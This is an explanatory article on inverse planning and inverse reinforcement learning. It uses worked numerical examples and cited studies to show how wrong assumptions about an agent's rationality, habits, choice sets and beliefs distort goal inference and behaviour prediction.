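# How wrong assumptions about rationality and belief distort goal inference and behaviour prediction

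## How inverse planning infers a goal and turns it into a forecast

Inverse planning infers an agent's goal by working out which goal would have made its observed actions sensible. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a goal and works out what to do. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. Once observers have inferred a goal, they can plan forwards from it to predict the agent's next moves, even in a place where nobody has watched the agent before. Cognitive scientists use the method to model how people read one another's intentions, and engineers use closely related methods to predict drivers' routes and to train machines on expert demonstrations.

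Goals are hard to infer because many goals can fit the same few actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) opens with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns round and starts to run. She may have changed her mind about where to go, she may have just posted a letter and be off on her next errand, or she may simply be erratic. To weigh these explanations, an observer needs an assumption about how agents turn goals and beliefs into actions. This assumption is called the planner model, and the observer's conclusions all depend on it.

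### States, actions and values

Most work on the subject describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. It consists of states (everything relevant about the world and the agent at one moment), the actions open to the agent in each state, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and a reward function. The reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to how much each state or action is worth to the agent. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues built for their experiments, a step north, south, east or west costs 1, a diagonal step costs √2, and standing still costs 1. The costs stop when the agent reaches its goal, so the best plan for an agent whose goal is A is to take the shortest path there.

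Because an action can affect later rewards as well as the immediate one, planners work with action values, usually called Q-values. Q_g(s, a) is the total reward that an agent with goal g can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir write it as the reward of the present state plus the expected value of the next state multiplied by a discount factor below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A model of a maze with an end point can omit the discount.

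A small example illustrates the rest of the method. A walker stands at a junction in a long corridor, with A five steps to the left and B five steps to the right. If the walker wants to reach A, going left first takes five steps, so Q_A(left) = −5. Going right first adds a step out and a step back, for a total of seven, so Q_A(right) = −7. Going left first is therefore two steps shorter than going right first if the goal is A, and two steps longer if the goal is B. After one step to the left, the totals for A are four and six, but the difference remains two until the walker reaches A or B.

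### From values to probabilities

A perfect planner always takes the action with the highest Q-value. An observer who assumed perfection would be in trouble at the first stray step, because one step to the right would rule out A for good. The usual remedy is Boltzmann rationality, a planner model in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s, a))

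The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The observer computes the exponential for every available action and divides each one by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient β sets how closely actions follow value. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action. Baker and colleagues describe a trade-off in setting β. A high β fits a walk along the shortest path very well and a meandering one very badly, while a low β fits most walks moderately well and none closely.

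With β = 1, a walker who wants to reach A will step left with probability e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷) ≈ 0.88 and right with probability 0.12. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the two Q-values, so they would be the same if A were fifty steps away.

The notation varies between papers. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) writes Q as a cost and so puts a minus sign in front of β. Ramachandran and Amir call the coefficient α and describe it as the observer's confidence in the agent's ability to choose well, which differs slightly from the agent's actual skill.

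### From actions to a goal

The observer now has a probability for each action under each goal, and Bayes' rule turns these around:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × P(a₂ | s₂, g) × …

P(g) is the prior, the probability the observer gave goal g before watching. The other factors together are the likelihood of the observed actions. Suppose the observer starts undecided between A and B, with each at 0.5. The walker then steps left, which had probability 0.88 under A and 0.12 under B, so the probability of A rises to 0.88. A second step left raises it to 0.98.

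Each left step multiplies the odds in favour of A by e², about 7.4, so two multiply them by about 55. A right step divides the odds by 7.4, so after a walker goes left, left and then right, the probability of A is 0.88, the same as after a single left step. The prior sets the starting odds. If A is a broom cupboard and the observer initially gives it one chance in ten, one left step raises its probability to 0.45 and two raise it to 0.86.

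Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in this way requires each choice to depend only on the goal and the current state. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the agent is trying to maximise its total reward and is not, for instance, exploring, and that its policy (its rule for choosing an action in each state) does not change over time or with what it has seen.

Much of the information about an agent's goal comes from the layout of its surroundings. In one of Baker and colleagues' mazes, a wall stands between the agent and goal B. When the wall is solid, a path around it is compatible with both A and B. When the wall has a gap, the same path counts against B, since an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap. The 16 people who watched these animations drew the same conclusion. Across 99 such stimuli, Baker and colleagues compared people's ratings of the possible goals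 with the results of several versions of the method. The closest match was a version in which the agent may occasionally change its goal along the way.

That version did better than the rule of thumb that an agent is heading for whatever it last moved towards. It also did better than a version with one fixed goal, in which only a low β can account for a detour, so the running woman would have to be a noisy walker. The explanations available to an observer therefore depend on the hypothesis space, which is the set of goals and planner models they consider. Bayes' rule spreads all the probability over that set, even if the true goal is missing from it.

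### From a goal to a forecast

To predict, the observer plans for every candidate goal and averages the results, giving each goal the weight it has earned:

P(next action | past actions) = Σ_g P(next action | s, g) × P(g | past actions)

After two left steps, the forecast of a third is 0.98 × 0.88 + 0.02 × 0.12, or about 0.87. This is slightly below the 0.88 that the observer would forecast if certain that the goal was A. Watching more steps can reduce uncertainty about the goal, but it can't push the forecast above 0.88, because the observer's planner model assumes that at β = 1 even a walker who wants A goes the wrong way about one time in eight.

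The choice of β therefore affects the inference and the forecast together. For the same walker, the same two steps and an even prior:

| β | A after one left step | A after two left steps | Forecast of a third left step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.98 | over 0.99 | 0.98 |

Counting left turns would have predicted the third step about as well as inferring the walker's goal. Inferring the goal helps when the surroundings change. If the same walker, whose goal has not changed, enters another building where A is to the right and B is to the left, the forecast is 0.87 for a step to the right. The observer can make this forecast without ever having seen the walker step right or enter that building. Counting past turns would wrongly predict a step to the left.

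*Bayesian models of human action understanding*, an earlier paper by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, describes this advantage of inverse planning over methods that learn an agent's habits directly. Those methods need many observations, and what they learn does not carry over when the environment changes and the agent has to adapt. Ramachandran and Amir, writing from an engineering perspective, similarly argue that a reward function is the most compact and transferable description of a task, since anyone who has it can compute a new policy for a new environment.

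People seem to predict this way too. In the earlier paper's experiment, 16 adults watched a cartoon mouse run to a piece of cheese from four different starting places, then rated which of two paths it would take from a fifth. When the mouse had always run more or less straight, they expected a direct run. When it had kept passing through one particular unmarked spot, they expected a direct run at first but moved towards the detour with each further example. Infants show something similar in a study by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues that the paper models. After watching a circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object, they looked longer, a sign of surprise, when the obstacle was out of the way and the circle still took its curved path.

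### Where the method comes from

Two research traditions arrived at nearly the same formulas. The machine learning version is called inverse reinforcement learning, after reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to act so as to collect reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour, and showed that the answer is rarely unique because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. One of them is zero everywhere, which makes every action optimal. Ng and Russell used heuristics to pick the reward function that best separates the observed behaviour from its alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead kept the whole set and assigned a probability to each member, using the Boltzmann likelihood and Bayes' rule in the form given above.

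A year later Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential to whole paths instead of single actions. In their model a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so two paths with equal reward are equally likely. The step-by-step Boltzmann model does not guarantee this. For example, if three equally good routes connect two places and two of them share their first stretch, the step-by-step model splits its probability equally at the first turning. The lone route gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each, whereas the path model gives each route a third. The name comes from the principle of maximum entropy, under which a modeller chooses, among all the distributions that fit the data, the one that adds no further assumptions.

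Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, over a road network of more than 300,000 segments. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route shared on average 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route. The step-by-step model reached 77.3 per cent, and a model that always picked the fastest route reached 72.4. Most of the gain over the fastest-route model therefore came from learning drivers' preferences, such as their dislike of certain turns and road types, and a smaller part came from the choice between the two exponential forms. Combined with Bayes' rule, the same model can infer a driver's unknown destination from part of a trip. In one example with five possible destinations, a taxi's westward travel soon makes the three eastern ones implausible, and the choice between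 the other two depends mostly on the prior. A later version of the model handles actions with uncertain outcomes. Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular formulation in the field in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

In cognitive science, inverse planning started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum turned this idea into a calculation whose results they could compare numerically with human judgments. Recent studies also use it to explain behaviour other than judgments about goals. Ying and colleagues had about 200 people play a treasure hunt in which they could either search for themselves or pay a smaller cost to watch another player who knew where things were. Their model inferred the other player's goal,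 simulated that player's coming moves and watched only while watching was worth the cost. Its predictions of how long people would watch had a correlation of 0.83 with their behaviour across game levels. The two halves of the human sample correlated with each other at 0.8, so a better model could have explained little more.

In its plain form, the calculation requires the observer to solve the planning problem for every candidate goal before the agent has moved. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, reduce this work by modelling an agent that plans only a little way ahead and replans as it goes, so the observer can extend a few partial plans as new actions arrive. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes a system that drops the fixed planner altogether, has a language model write short programs that might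 reproduce the agent's behaviour, and applies Bayes' rule to the programs.

### Where the planner model enters

The planner model is the term P(a | s, g) in the formulas above, which contains β and the Q-values. The observer uses it twice, once in the likelihood to weigh the goals and once in the forecast to predict behaviour under each goal. An observer with a mistaken planner model can therefore favour the wrong goal, and can also mispredict behaviour when the inferred goal is correct.

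Inverse planning is hard to outperform when its planner model is correct. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), an observer with a Boltzmann likelihood identified the correct goal in 34.8 per cent of cases after seeing half of a route and in 67.7 per cent after seeing nine tenths of it. The best neural network the paper reports in detail reached 55.6 per cent after seeing the whole route. But the agents in that test walked near-shortest paths, as the likelihood assumes.

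Nobody has a planner model of that quality for people. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists the three in common use as perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and the causal-entropy form. All three describe an agent that does what is best for its goals, with at most some noise. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) separates the standard agent into assumptions that an observer can relax one at a time. Three of these assumptions matter most.

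The exponential encodes the assumption of random error. It treats every departure from the best action as a chance slip, which is rarer the more value the agent loses by it, and so leaves out any bias that pushes the agent the same way each time. The Q-values encode the assumptions of full knowledge and time consistency. The observer computes them from their own map of the world and attributes them to the agent, who may hold false beliefs about that world. The observer also values later rewards as the agent weighs them now and assumes the agent will rank its options the same way when it reaches them, which leaves out preferences that reverse as a temptation comes near.

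## Treating every deviation as random error

In the Boltzmann model, mistakes are independent of one another, and a mistake is less likely the more reward it loses. With β = 1 and a reward of −1 per step, a move that wastes ten steps is about 22,000 times less likely than the best move. This is a reasonable description of slips, since a distracted walker may overshoot a turning by a few paces but will seldom walk to the wrong end of town.

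The assumption that mistakes are independent is harder to defend. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) point out that, under this assumption, an observer who already knows the agent's goal will make the same forecast for a given state whatever the agent did earlier. In their example, a commuter has three routes to work and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. On the fifth day, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B, with the same probability as on the first.

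If the observer doesn't know the goal, past actions change the forecast only by changing the inferred goal, so a habit counts only as evidence of what the agent wants.

### One habit counted ten times

Suppose a woman walks to the library every morning along the canal, out of habit. The canal path also leads to the station, and the observer's planner model gives each step along it a probability of 0.8 if she is going to the station and 0.4 if she is going to the library. Each step is twice as likely under the wrong goal, so when the observer multiplies the probabilities over ten steps, the evidence favours the station by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1.

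The ten steps show only that she takes the canal path, and an observer who allowed for habits would count that as one piece of evidence. Suppose this second observer thinks that one library-goer in five has the canal habit and follows the path as reliably as someone going to the station. After n steps, the odds in favour of the station are 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/2ⁿ).

| Steps seen | Odds for the station, independent errors | Odds for the station, habit allowed |
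|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 20 | over a million to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The second observer is still wrong about where she is going, but the odds on the wrong destination never rise above 5 to 1, so one glimpse of a library card could correct the mistake. The first observer becomes more certain of the same mistake with every step. The 5 to 1 limit depends on the guess of one in five, and a guess of one in a hundred would raise it to 100 to 1. The second observer therefore needs some knowledge of how common such habits are.

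Laidlaw and Dragan tested the independence assumption on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The goal is known, so any bad prediction had to come from the planner model. In all three kitchens they studied, the Boltzmann model predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing. Players kept returning to the same spot and making the same inefficient move, but the model still predicted the efficient one.

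Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative keeps the exponential but applies it to whole policies: P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)), where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. The agent in effect draws one policy and sticks to it, so watching a player shows which policy they drew. After less than three minutes of play, this model predicted people nearly as well as one trained on a separate set of human games. Laidlaw and Dragan expect it to infer unknown goals better too, but they did not test this.

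### β has no meaning until the rewards have a scale

The Boltzmann model describes how error-prone an agent is with a single parameter, β, which always multiplies value (β × Q). Doubling every reward and halving β therefore leaves every choice probability unchanged. In the corridor, a walker with β = 1 who loses 1 unit of reward per step and a walker with β = 0.5 who loses 2 units per step both go the right way 88 per cent of the time. An observer can't tell from this behaviour whether a walker cares more about the steps but chooses less carefully, or cares less and chooses more carefully.

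The modeller must therefore fix the scale of the rewards before β can measure the agent's reliability. In the corridor, setting the penalty for each step at 1 does this. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, do it by considering only reward functions of the same overall size. They point out that much earlier work fixed β by rule of thumb or left it out of the formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. The level of reliability that a β of 1 implies depends on the units in which the modeller wrote the rewards.

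### Why it is worse to set β too high

Ghosal and colleagues measured how much a wrong β harms reward inference. Their simulated people moved around a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, and an observer had to infer how much each of four colours was worth. As evidence, the people demonstrated a path, chose between two paths, or stopped a moving robot at a point of their choice. One observer always assumed β = 1. A second fitted β to each simulated person after watching them pursue four known reward functions, five times each. A third received the true β. The researchers then computed a plan for each inferred reward function and measured the plan's regret under the true one, where 0 matches the best possible plan and 1 matches random behaviour.

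When people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, the observer who assumed β = 1 did far worse than the one who fitted β. Fitting β worked nearly as well as knowing its true value. When people were more reliable than β = 1 implies, assuming β = 1 did little harm.

The corridor example shows why underestimating β differs from overestimating it. A walker whose true β is 0.5 steps towards their goal 73 per cent of the time. After the first step, three observers with an even prior all favour the goal the walker stepped towards, and all three are wrong 27 per cent of the time. The observer who assumes β = 0.1 is 55 per cent sure, the one who correctly assumes 0.5 is 73 per cent sure, and the one who assumes 2 is 98 per cent sure. When the walker steps away from their goal, the third observer is therefore almost certain of the wrong one.

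Ghosal and colleagues prove a general result that when a person's choice is worse than the best one by some amount, its probability under the true reward function is at most exp(−β × that amount). For a choice that is worse by 2, the limit is 0.37 if the observer assumes β = 0.5 and about 0.00005 if the observer assumes β = 5, so a single mistake can almost rule out the true reward function when the assumed β is high.

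They also argue that a low β is safe with a person who never errs, because the true reward function remains a best explanation of the person's choices at any β. The proof is flawed because it compares only the numerators of the Boltzmann formula. A false reward function can fit better if it makes the chosen option win by a wider margin. It is still true that when the person chooses the best option, the true reward function never gives that choice a lower probability than random choice would. A low β thus makes good evidence count for less, and the observer can compensate by watching longer.

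The asymmetry extends to people whose errors are not random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who fixed on the most intense moment of an experience, or who were too optimistic about their chances. Fitting β reduced regret for the first two and did nothing for the third. In a test that combined the first two biases, reported in an appendix to the 2022 preprint of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 for an observer who knew the biases exactly. In another test in the appendix, which simulated short-sighted people, assuming β = 5 gave worse results than assuming 1, and assuming 0.5 gave better results. Much of the benefit of fitting seems to come from caution, since a lower β stops the observer from reading too much into behaviour that the model can't explain.

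But being cautious doesn't let the observer recover the goal. When the simulated people were extremely short-sighted, some Boltzmann agent imitated them closely, and the fitted β was stable across reward functions. The model looked sound by both checks, yet the observer still did worse than one who knew about the bias. Every candidate reward function explained the behaviour about equally well, so the observer couldn't identify the true one with any value of β.

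Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study with seven people, who saw each reward function on screen before demonstrating paths and comparing them. They made demonstrating hard on purpose by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding if the person pressed nothing. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. β therefore had to differ between tasks for the same seven people, so it describes a person using a particular interface, and a value fitted in one setting may mislead in another. Lerner's *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) goes further and lets β vary from state to state. To calibrate β, Ghosal and colleagues also relied on telling people what to want, which an observer can rarely do outside the laboratory.

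### Learning how the agent errs

Another approach learns from examples how the agent actually behaves, instead of describing its errors with a number. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) starts from a case where a habit is useful evidence. A person leaves home for either a grocery shop to the north-east or an office to the south-east. Going east first is one of two equally short ways to the shop, so an observer who assumes good planning learns nothing from an eastward start. But this person always goes to the shop by way of a park to the north, and an observer who knew that would conclude from the eastward start that the person is going to the office.

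GRAIL trains a separate policy for each candidate goal on demonstrations of the agent pursuing it. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. Two others train the policy against a second network that learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. To recognise a goal, GRAIL compares the actions seen so far with those each policy would have taken and picks the goal whose policy comes closest, without needing a planner or β.

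Elhadad and colleagues compared GRAIL with a recogniser that learns Q-values for each goal by trial and error and turns them into a Boltzmann-style policy. On a nine-by-nine grid, some agents took the shortest path, and others also made pointless about-turns. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how often the method is right when it names a goal with the share of trips to each goal that it identifies correctly. A perfect score is 1.

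| Candidate goals | Share of path seen | Agents with about-turns: Q-learning | Agents with about-turns: cloning | Shortest-path agents: Q-learning | Shortest-path agents: cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Cloning helped most with erratic agents and many possible goals. It brought no gain with two goals and 10 per cent of the path visible, and with shortest-path agents it did worse than Q-learning in every condition tested. When the planning assumption is true, it provides more information than a few demonstrations can. However, one of the adversarially trained versions of GRAIL beat Q-learning on shortest-path agents, by 0.92 to 0.87, with six goals and 30 per cent of the path visible.

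Elhadad and colleagues also built the park example into the grid. All versions of GRAIL scored a perfect 1 from the first 20 to 40 per cent of the path, while the Q-learning recogniser scored between 0.3 and 0.5, about as well as guessing.

These gains come from small and artificial tests. The researchers scripted the about-turns and the preferred routes, and the test agents followed the same script as the demonstration agents, so the design nearly guarantees a perfect score on the park example. Each run had seven demonstrations per goal for training and only three paths per goal for testing. An appendix to the preprint of *GRAIL* gives 95 per cent confidence intervals over ten runs. For six goals with 30 per cent of the path visible, they are 0.38 to 0.76 for Q-learning and 0.71 to 0.96 for cloning. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

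GRAIL also lacks some of the advantages of inverse planning. It can recognise only the goals on its list, and it needs demonstrations for each. Elhadad and colleagues didn't test it in settings that differ from those of the demonstrations. If the walker from the corridor entered a new building, GRAIL would have no relevant examples, but an observer with a planner could still make a prediction.

### Counting the alternatives

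The Boltzmann formula can also be wrong about an agent who makes no mistakes. The probability it gives a choice depends on its denominator, which sums over every option the agent had. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two equally good routes round an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right. A Boltzmann model over whole paths gives each a probability of one half. If the modeller adds two slight variations of the right-hand route, there are four equally good paths, and the probability of going left drops to a quarter, although the left-hand route is no worse than before.

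The formula comes from a theory of choice between distinct options, such as different products, and critics pointed out long ago that duplicate options distort its predictions. The problem is hard to avoid with movement, because countless other paths lie between any two paths through open space, and they are more densely packed in some regions than in others.

The remedy that Bobu and colleagues propose, called LESS, divides the weight of each path by a measure of how many similar paths surround it:

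p(path) ∝ exp(reward of path) / density of similar paths

Under LESS, three near-copies of a route count roughly as one option. To test whether LESS or the Boltzmann model fits people better, an online study showed participants either one good route on each side of an obstacle or one on the left and three on the right. With one on each side, 47.5 per cent chose left. With three on the right, the Boltzmann model predicted that this would fall to 23 per cent, and LESS predicted no change. In fact, 41 per cent chose left. This differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one, though only 37 people saw the version with three routes on the right, and the true effect may lie between the two predictions.

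The miscount affects inferred goals as well as forecasts. Suppose people are indifferent between left and right and split evenly in the version with three right-hand routes. A Boltzmann observer with β = 1 expects a quarter of them to go left. When half do, the observer wrongly concludes that the left-hand route is worth 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) more to them than each of the others. More generally, Bobu and colleagues show that the Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstration that has many similar alternatives and too much from one that has few.

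In simulations, whichever model the simulated people followed, LESS or Boltzmann, recovered their true preferences better. The case for LESS therefore depends on how people actually choose, and the evidence on that is the small online study. A test with a robot arm gave mixed results. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a coffee mug, and the researchers checked whether the inferred preferences stayed the same when they changed the sample of alternative paths in the denominator. In two of the three tasks, the preferences inferred by LESS changed less when the models learned from one person's demonstration, but those inferred by the Boltzmann model changed less when the models learned from all twelve people together.

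The denominator is also wrong if it includes options the agent never considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye. The shopper didn't notice a cheaper, larger packet on the same shelf. An observer who counts both packets as options infers that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

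Freedman and colleagues simulated errors of this kind in small grid worlds with lava to avoid. Typically, a wrong list of options did not change the observer's plan enough to cause any loss. A few very bad cases raised the average loss. In the worst of them, the agent's choice appeared to be the worst available option for its true goal, so the observer learned the opposite of what the agent wanted.

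## Assuming the agent knows what the observer knows

The shopper who missed the cheaper peanuts chose sensibly among the packets they had noticed. The observer wrongly assumed that the shopper knew what was on the shelf. Ordinary inverse planning makes the same assumption about everything in the agent's world, so when an agent acts on a false belief, the observer has to explain the action as a slip or attribute to the agent a preference it doesn't have.

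### How a false belief looks like a preference

A closed box on the left holds silver, and a closed box on the right holds gold. An agent values gold at 10 and silver at 2, and is 90 per cent sure that the gold is in the left box. The agent expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 from going left and 2.8 from going right, so it goes left.

The observer knows what the boxes hold and initially considers it equally likely that the agent values gold at 10 and silver at 2, or the reverse. If the observer assumes the agent also knows what the boxes hold and sets β = 1, an agent that prefers gold goes left with probability 1/(1 + e⁸), about 0.0003, and one that prefers silver goes left with probability 0.9997. After seeing the agent go left, the observer puts the odds that it prefers silver at e⁸ to 1, or about 2,981 to 1.

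Now suppose the observer allows a 10 per cent chance that the agent has the false belief described above. The table gives the probability of going left in each of the four possible cases.

| Agent prefers | Agent knows the left box holds silver | Agent is 90% sure the left box holds gold |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.0003 | 0.998 |
| Silver | 0.9997 | 0.002 |

If we weight the columns by 0.9 and 0.1, a gold-lover goes left with probability 0.100 and a silver-lover with probability 0.900. The odds that the agent prefers silver fall to about 9 to 1.

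A mistaken gold-lover and a well-informed silver-lover were both nearly certain to step left, so the step did almost nothing to distinguish them. The 9 to 1 odds come almost entirely from the observer's guess about how common the false belief is. If the observer had seen the agent read a misleading label on the left box, and so had given the false belief a 90 per cent chance, the same step would favour gold at about 9 to 1.

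Changing β doesn't solve the problem. At β = 2, the odds for the observer who assumes full knowledge rise to almost 9 million to 1. At β = 0.1 they drop to 2.2 to 1, which still favours silver.

Then someone opens both boxes and the agent chooses again. It can now see the contents, so it takes the gold with probability 0.9997.

| | Observer who assumes full knowledge | Observer who allows a 10% chance of the false belief |
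|---|---|---|
| Forecast that the agent will take the gold | 0.0007 | 0.10 |
| Odds after it takes the gold | even | about 330 to 1 for gold |

Both observers expected the agent to choose silver. The observer who allowed for a false belief still gave the correct explanation a probability of 10 per cent, and one informed choice was enough to establish it. The observer who assumed full knowledge had given the actual outcome a probability of about 1 in 1,500. This observer now has one choice in favour of silver and an equally strong one in favour of gold, and so is as undecided as before the agent first moved.

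### Inferring beliefs and goals together

The general remedy is to put a belief state inside the planner model. The agent's action then depends on what it believes, b, instead of on the actual state, s, and the observer infers the belief together with the goal. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, by Ying and colleagues, and *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) use the same formula. When the observer can see the states, it comes to

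P(g, b₀…b_T | a₁…a_T) ∝ P(g) × P(b₀ | s₀) × ∏ P(a_t | b_{t−1}, g) × P(b_t | s_t)

The observer multiplies the terms after ∏ over all the time steps. P(b₀ | s₀) is the observer's guess about what the agent believed at the start, and P(b_t | s_t) describes how the agent's beliefs follow what happens around it. Setting every belief equal to the actual state brings back the ordinary formula. The extra term enlarges the hypothesis space, because the observer has to consider every combination of goal and belief. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman model agents that can be ignorant and whose preferences can also shift over time.

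Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested whether people reason this way. In their main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. The campus has two parking spaces for three possible trucks: Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. From the office door he can see the Korean truck in the near space, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and buys Korean food.

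People who watched this concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although there was none on campus. An observer who assumes the student knew where the trucks were can't explain the walk, because he would have stopped at the first truck if he wanted Korean food and wouldn't have turned back if he wanted Lebanese food.

Baker and colleagues built a model in which the agent sees whatever is in its line of sight, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and plans from them, with Boltzmann noise in its choices. The table shows how well this model and three simpler ones correlated with the average ratings of 16 people across 73 scenarios.

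| Model | Ratings of what the agent wanted | Ratings of what the agent believed |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires inferred together | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Agent knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs the agent nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Direction of movement only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The full-knowledge model could not match the ratings of beliefs, because it assumes that the agent always knows what the observer knows. It also did worse on desires, as expected from the two-box example. The model based on movement alone matched the ratings of beliefs about as well as the joint model did, but it needed ten weights fitted to the ratings and had the lowest correlation with the ratings of desires.

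The 0.91 correlation for desires mostly reflects differences between seven broad types of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far space and coming back. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the joint model's predictions for individual scenarios no longer correlated with the ratings of desires. They also left out five scenarios that made no sense as the behaviour of a rational agent. The experiment is good evidence that people infer beliefs and goals together, but it did not test how often such inferences are correct, because the student was an animated triangle with no real desires.

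An observer can use the same calculation to learn about the world. In a second experiment, participants couldn't see where three food carts stood, but they knew that the agent preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A and B might be closed. In one scenario, the agent looked at the north position, then the west one, and returned north to buy. People inferred that B was in the north, A in the west and C in the east. If C had been in the west, the agent would have gone on to look for A in the east. Since it turned back without buying, A must have been in the west and closed. The joint model correlated with people's ratings at 0.91, and the full-knowledge model at 0.63.

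In the treasure hunt of Ying and colleagues, players could reasonably assume that the other player was well informed, because the researchers had told them so. One of several wizards on the map held an amulet that a player needed. On one map, people watched for about three steps on average, roughly until the other player turned towards a particular wizard. When the researchers added two more wizards to the same map, people watched for seven steps. Assuming that an agent knows more than the observer is useful whenever it is true, and an observer can often check this by considering what the agent could have seen.

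### Wrong beliefs about how the world works

An agent can see everything around it and still be wrong about what its actions will do. Someone who believes the left button moves a cursor to the right will press it to reach a target on the right, and an observer who assumes they understand the buttons will infer that the target is on the left. People also tend to underestimate the inertia of moving objects, which is a milder version of the same problem.

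In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) use an agent's behaviour to infer how it believes its actions change the world. They call these beliefs the agent's internal dynamics. Their planner model is close to the Boltzmann model, but it computes the Q-values from the internal dynamics. They first watch the agent perform tasks whose goals they know, and look for the internal dynamics that make its actions most probable. They then hold those dynamics fixed and infer the goals of new tasks.

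One known task is not enough to infer what an agent believes its actions do. If the agent has only tried to reach one target, an observer can explain everything it did by supposing that it believes every action leads straight to the target. Behaviour on several tasks rules out this explanation, because the same beliefs have to account for the pursuit of different targets. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the agent's possible beliefs to outcomes that some action could produce. This helped when the false beliefs followed a regular pattern, but did not help reliably when they were more erratic.

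An appendix to the preprint of *Where Do You Think You're Going?* describes simulated people on a seven-by-seven grid who were wrong about what their buttons did. The paper's method learned their false beliefs accurately when the confusion was the same all over the grid, but had more trouble when it differed from square to square. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that these people understood the buttons, failed to recover their rewards until it was given the learned beliefs. Learning beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

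The study also included 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. From 45 attempts per person, the method inferred internal dynamics in which the game ran slower than it really did. When a player pressed a key, Reddy and colleagues' software used these dynamics to work out where the player expected the craft to go, then chose the action that would actually take it there.

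With this help, people landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also made 84 actions a minute instead of 18.

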